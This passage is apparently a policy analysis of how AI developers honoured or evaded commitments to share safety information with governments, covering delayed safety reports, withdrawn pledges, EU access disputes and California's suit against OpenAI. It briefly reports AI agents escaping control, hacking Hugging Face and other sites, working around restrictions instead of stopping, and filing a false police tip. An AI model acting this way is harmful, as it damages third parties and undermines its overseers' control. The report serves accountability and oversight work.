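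Soon afterwards, Anthropic gave the institute access to Claude 3.5 Sonnet before the model's release in June 2024, about seven months after the summit. The British and American institutes then jointly tested OpenAI's o1 model before its full release that December. The earlier lack of access therefore looks more like a delay over undefined terms than a refusal. The public learned of the delay from journalists citing unnamed sources, perhaps because an institute that depends on developers to grant access voluntarily has little to gain by complaining about them.

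### Safety reports that came after the model

The White House commitments also included publishing a safety report for each significant new model, but they set no deadline. In 2025 several reports came out well after the models they described.

| Model | First public release | Safety report | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's deep research | February 2 | February 25 | 23 days |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 25 | April 16 | 22 days |
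| xAI's Grok 4 | July 9 | August 20 | 42 days |

In two cases, whether a report was due depended on how the company labeled its own model. Google called the first version of Gemini 2.5 Pro experimental. OpenAI published no separate report for GPT-4.1, released in April, because it did not consider the model a frontier model.

Journalists and rival developers' employees pointed out the gaps. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the promises it made at the Seoul summit. Google replied that it was keeping them and that UK AISI had been among its testers. No company was fined, because none had broken the law.

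xAI also missed a deadline that it had set itself. In February 2025 it published a draft safety framework and promised a revised version within three months, but the new framework did not appear until August 20. This is a proven breach of a promise, though not of a legal duty, and it is easy to prove only because xAI had named a date.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

In its first safety policy, in 2023, Anthropic said it would pause training more powerful models if its safety measures were not ready for them. In February 2026 it dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that it would help no one if Anthropic stopped while its competitors carried on.

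This withdrawal was lawful. Anthropic had always kept the right to revise the policy, and it announced the change publicly. The decision did hurt its reputation. In November the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", partly because of this decision, and counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. Outsiders did not lose access, and the revised policy introduced the regular risk reports that METR has since reviewed.

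A law offers little protection if it enforces only what a company has promised. California's SB 53 can penalise a large developer for breaking its own framework, but a developer that expects to break a promise can first remove it from the framework, provided that it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

Other frameworks have also weakened. Stelling and colleagues found revisions that made commitments vaguer or less demanding without clear justification. Several companies also measured risk relative to their competitors, so if one lowered its standards, the others could follow and still comply with their own policies.

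### A disputed phrase in OpenAI's framework

The first public allegation of a breach of SB 53 came about five weeks after the law took effect. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it rated "high" for hacking risk. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused the company of skipping safeguards that its framework required for such models. The safeguards were meant to stop a model from deceiving its makers or hiding its abilities.

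OpenAI said the safeguards applied only when high hacking risk occurred "in conjunction with" an ability to work independently for long periods, which its tests suggested the model lacked. It accepted that it had no definitive test for this ability and relied on proxies. It also admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and said it had clarified the wording in the model's safety report.

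The public learned how OpenAI interpreted the rule from the same document that reported the release. OpenAI may have always intended this interpretation, but nobody outside the company could check. California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, no public penalty has followed, and the allegation remains unproven.

### European requests for Claude Mythos

When Anthropic announced Mythos's hacking abilities in April 2026, it gave a preview of the model to a small group of mainly American companies so they could fix flaws in their software. The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* reports that the European Commission tried for weeks to get access and failed, while OpenAI shared its cybersecurity model with the Commission's AI Office.

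Anthropic also declined to discuss Mythos with members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, a Commission spokesperson answered that the AI Office would secure access "if needed" once its enforcement powers began in August.

The decision may not have been Anthropic's alone. A person familiar with the talks said EU access would probably need US government approval, according to the Miami Herald's *EU braces for talks with Anthropic on access to Mythos AI model*.

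In early June, Anthropic agreed to let ENISA into the preview programme (Bloomberg, *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release*, 2026). The June export controls came less than two weeks later and led Anthropic to disable its newest models worldwide, because it could not verify users' nationality on shared cloud computers (The Next Web, 2026). On July 1 the Commission said the invitation had still not led to effective access (MLex, *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access*, 2026).

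Anthropic had not offered the EU access in the spring, so it broke no known promise then. It later made an offer that would have given ENISA access to the model but not to Anthropic's own results, and another government blocked it. An access arrangement with a foreign developer therefore needs to specify what happens if the developer's own government forbids it to comply.

### How the companies answered for the July hacks

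OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered a good deal about the attack on Hugging Face and Claude's intrusions, which they disclosed in July 2026. A European Commission official quoted in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* said both companies had told the Commission before the public knew.

OpenAI disclosed more than California's SB 53 required. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the escape fell outside the state's disclosure rules. In August, OpenAI asked for the law to cover models still in training or evaluation.

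The Commission soon asked for more than the companies had volunteered. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, says that the Commission's AI Office found their documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the office's first requests to August 24, and Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to August 29. The requests on safety covered security, external evaluations, and how companies monitor models after release.

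Both companies replied. In early December the Commission was still assessing their answers, but people familiar with the matter expected it to open formal proceedings that month or in January, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. The AI Act exempts some research, and *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the law covers these incidents. The Commission has not announced any finding of a breach or any fine.

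CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports that the attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed the company at the end of September and that OpenAI said it looked forward to providing information. Less than seven weeks later, Bonta sued OpenAI under consumer protection and public nuisance laws.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. It also says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but would not give details of every incident it knew about.

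OpenAI denies stonewalling. It says it briefed the attorney general's office several times and has found no other incident as severe as the attack on Hugging Face (Myrow, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*). The state disputes this and points to an OpenAI agent that hacked an Australian government health statistics portal in June.

Bonta's strongest evidence that the answer was incomplete is the total OpenAI gave him. Without it, his office could not have known how much the few dozen redacted messages left out. An evaluation register would give officials such a total before any dispute.

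The suit could produce a fuller account, because each side can demand documents from the other. But Myrow points out that this depends on the case not settling before trial. Bonta also wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from them, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), so the suit could eventually cost OpenAI far more than SB 53's fines.

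### The false tip in Philadelphia

On October 9, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic described the impact as minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

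In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police had marked the tip as spam. When they learned where it came from, they called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

The delay is established, but nobody has identified a reporting deadline that it broke. A false tip that nobody acted on would probably not count as a critical safety incident under SB 53. It also matters how much of the two months passed before Anthropic noticed, because a company cannot report a problem before finding it. According to the complaint against OpenAI, it too learned of its agents' attack only days later, when Hugging Face told it.

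Reporting deadlines that start at discovery, such as the 72 hours in New York's RAISE Act, do not limit how long a company can take to find an incident. A company that took 58 days to find one and three more to report it would comply, although the victim would wait 61 days. An access arrangement should also set a deadline for searching the records, for example by requiring a scan of every test transcript within a week.

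Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that companies have often disclosed escapes by their AI systems weeks or months afterwards, and in some cases only after independent researchers found them.

### The cases side by side

| Case | What the company owed | What happened | Who noticed | Cost to the company | Access afterwards | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
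| White House commitments | Sharing risk information with governments | Public evidence for 2 of 16 companies | Academics | Low scores | Testing agreements continued | Unproven |
| British access, 2023–24 | Early access, with no date | Slow start at several companies | Journalists | Bad publicity | Grew from June 2024 | Delay proven; no legal duty |
| Safety reports, 2025 | Reports, with no deadline | Gaps of 22 to 42 days | Journalists, rivals, politicians | Bad publicity | Reports appeared | Delay proven; breach disputed |
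| xAI's framework | Revised version within three months | About three months late | Watchdog groups | Bad publicity | Framework appeared | Proven breach of a voluntary promise |
| Anthropic's pause | A pause if safeguards were not ready | Company dropped the promise | Company announced it | Damage to reputation | Risk reports began | Lawful withdrawal |
| Mythos and the EU | Nothing, then an invitation | Refusal, then US controls | European Commission | Political pressure | Not effective by July 1 | Lawful refusal |
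| GPT-5.3-Codex | Following its own framework | Release without disputed safeguards | Watchdog group | No known penalty | No known change | Allegation |
| EU requests to OpenAI and Anthropic | Complete, accurate answers | Both replied | AI Office | Possible formal proceedings | Continuing | Under assessment |
| California's subpoenas to OpenAI | Documents the state demanded | State calls the reply inadequate | Attorney general | Lawsuit | In dispute | Allegation |
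| False police tip | No specific deadline identified | Two-month delay | Anthropic | Criticism | No known change | Delay proven; no known breach |

### Which terms have faced a real test

Most of these disputes were about wording. OpenAI and its critics disagreed about when a safeguard applied, Google and its critics disagreed about when a report was due, and the British institute was promised access without a date. Companies tested the vague terms first, as one would expect if keeping a promise is burdensome and breaking it openly is embarrassing.

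The stronger terms in this field have hardly been tested. No frontier developer has paid a publicly known fine under SB 53 or the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. No government runs the kind of evaluation register described earlier, so no company has had to explain a gap in one. METR's staff had worked inside Anthropic for only about two months. The limits on what officials may do with shared results are also largely untested, because the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was about terms of use rather than the use of shared results.

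There is no public case of a developer hiding a completed evaluation that it owed to a government. This is weak evidence of compliance, because few developers owed such results before August 2025 and officials usually had no list to check them against. If a company had left out five of its 100 evaluations, the public record would probably look the same.

### Did monitoring and penalties make a difference?

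The Commission's dealings with Anthropic come closest to a before-and-after comparison. In May 2026, Anthropic could turn the Commission down without risking a fine. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that by the autumn, the AI Office could penalise a company that failed to respond. Anthropic answered the office's questions that autumn.

That fits the view that penalties help, but other things had changed too. The Commission first wanted a model and later wanted information, which is easier to give. Anthropic had just admitted to serious incidents and had briefed the Commission about them before the powers took effect.

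California's case suggests that even a binding demand may not get a government the information it wants. The state subpoenaed OpenAI and was dissatisfied enough with the reply to sue. The AI Office may also conclude that the replies it received were unsatisfactory. Until it states its view, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI was more forthcoming with the Office than with California.

Compliance is easier to monitor when the duty is to publish something. According to Mondaq, the AI Office also wrote to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor joined informal talks about compliance. The office didn't need inspectors to find them, because anyone could see that the summaries were missing. Some may not be in breach, since companies have until August 2027 to comply for older models.

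Outside inspection has had one encouraging result: Anthropic's staff found the fourth Claude intrusion while preparing material for METR. An outsider's request can therefore lead a company to discover facts before the outsider reviews any material. But this is a single case, at a company that had invited the reviewers.

Simply counting breaches would be misleading because more problems are found when there are inspectors and investigators, so a better-monitored company can look worse. OpenAI had the highest score in the White House study and now faces the most serious allegations, partly because it has published so much about its failures.

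The sample is also very small. Suppose ten developers each kept an arrangement for a year without a breach. If each developer had a 26% chance of a breach that year, this record would still occur about one time in twenty. There are even fewer frontier developers, and each has different terms, so we cannot tell from the record whether fines work better than inspection, or whether either works without the other.

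Secrecy makes the problem worse. CAISI's count of its evaluations leaves out any model a developer chose not to submit, and the White House has not published its testing framework. An agency could fix part of this by publishing how many requests it made, how many each company refused or answered late, and how many are still open.

A regulator would also need enough people to read developers' answers. The EU's evaluation unit had 36 people just before its powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). A unit that small may take months to notice that an answer is incomplete.

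### Five forms of defection and their early signs

A developer that wants to share less rarely has to say so. It can refuse a request, delay its answer, interpret a term more narrowly, renegotiate the agreement or leave it. There was some warning in several of the cases above.

| Form | Recent example | Early sign |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Anthropic declining to discuss Mythos with European politicians | Procedural reasons for declining meetings; replies that contain only public material |
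| Delay | Safety reports 22 to 42 days after release | New labels such as "experimental"; a growing gap between first use and the report |
| Narrowing | OpenAI's reading of its safeguards rule | A definition that first appears in the document it excuses |
| Renegotiation | Anthropic dropping its promise to pause | Drafts in which "will" becomes "may", or a duty starts to depend on competitors |
| Exit | President Trump revoking the 2023 reporting order | Public promises to repeal; departing contacts whom nobody replaces |

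Officials can track most of these signs with a spreadsheet. For each request, they could record the dates they sent it and received a reply, and how many pages contained something they could not have found online. If a company's replies took 10 days in the spring and 30 in the autumn, or the share of pages with new material fell from 80% to 20%, the agency would have reason to call a meeting before the next big release. It should also save every version of a company's framework and compare the wording, since a company may not mention that it has removed a promise.

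None of these signs proves bad faith. Replies slow down when key staff are on holiday, and a company may clarify a definition because it really was unclear. When the agency notices a sign, it should ask the company to explain it by a deadline and keep the answer. One unconvincing explanation means little, but three in the months before a launch would justify using stronger powers, if the agency has any.

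Developers have reason to watch governments in the same way. The proposed testing period fell from 90 days to 30 after overnight lobbying that few outsiders could have foreseen. The repeal of the 2023 reporting order was much easier to predict, because the Republican Party had promised it in its July 2024 platform, six months before Trump repealed the order.
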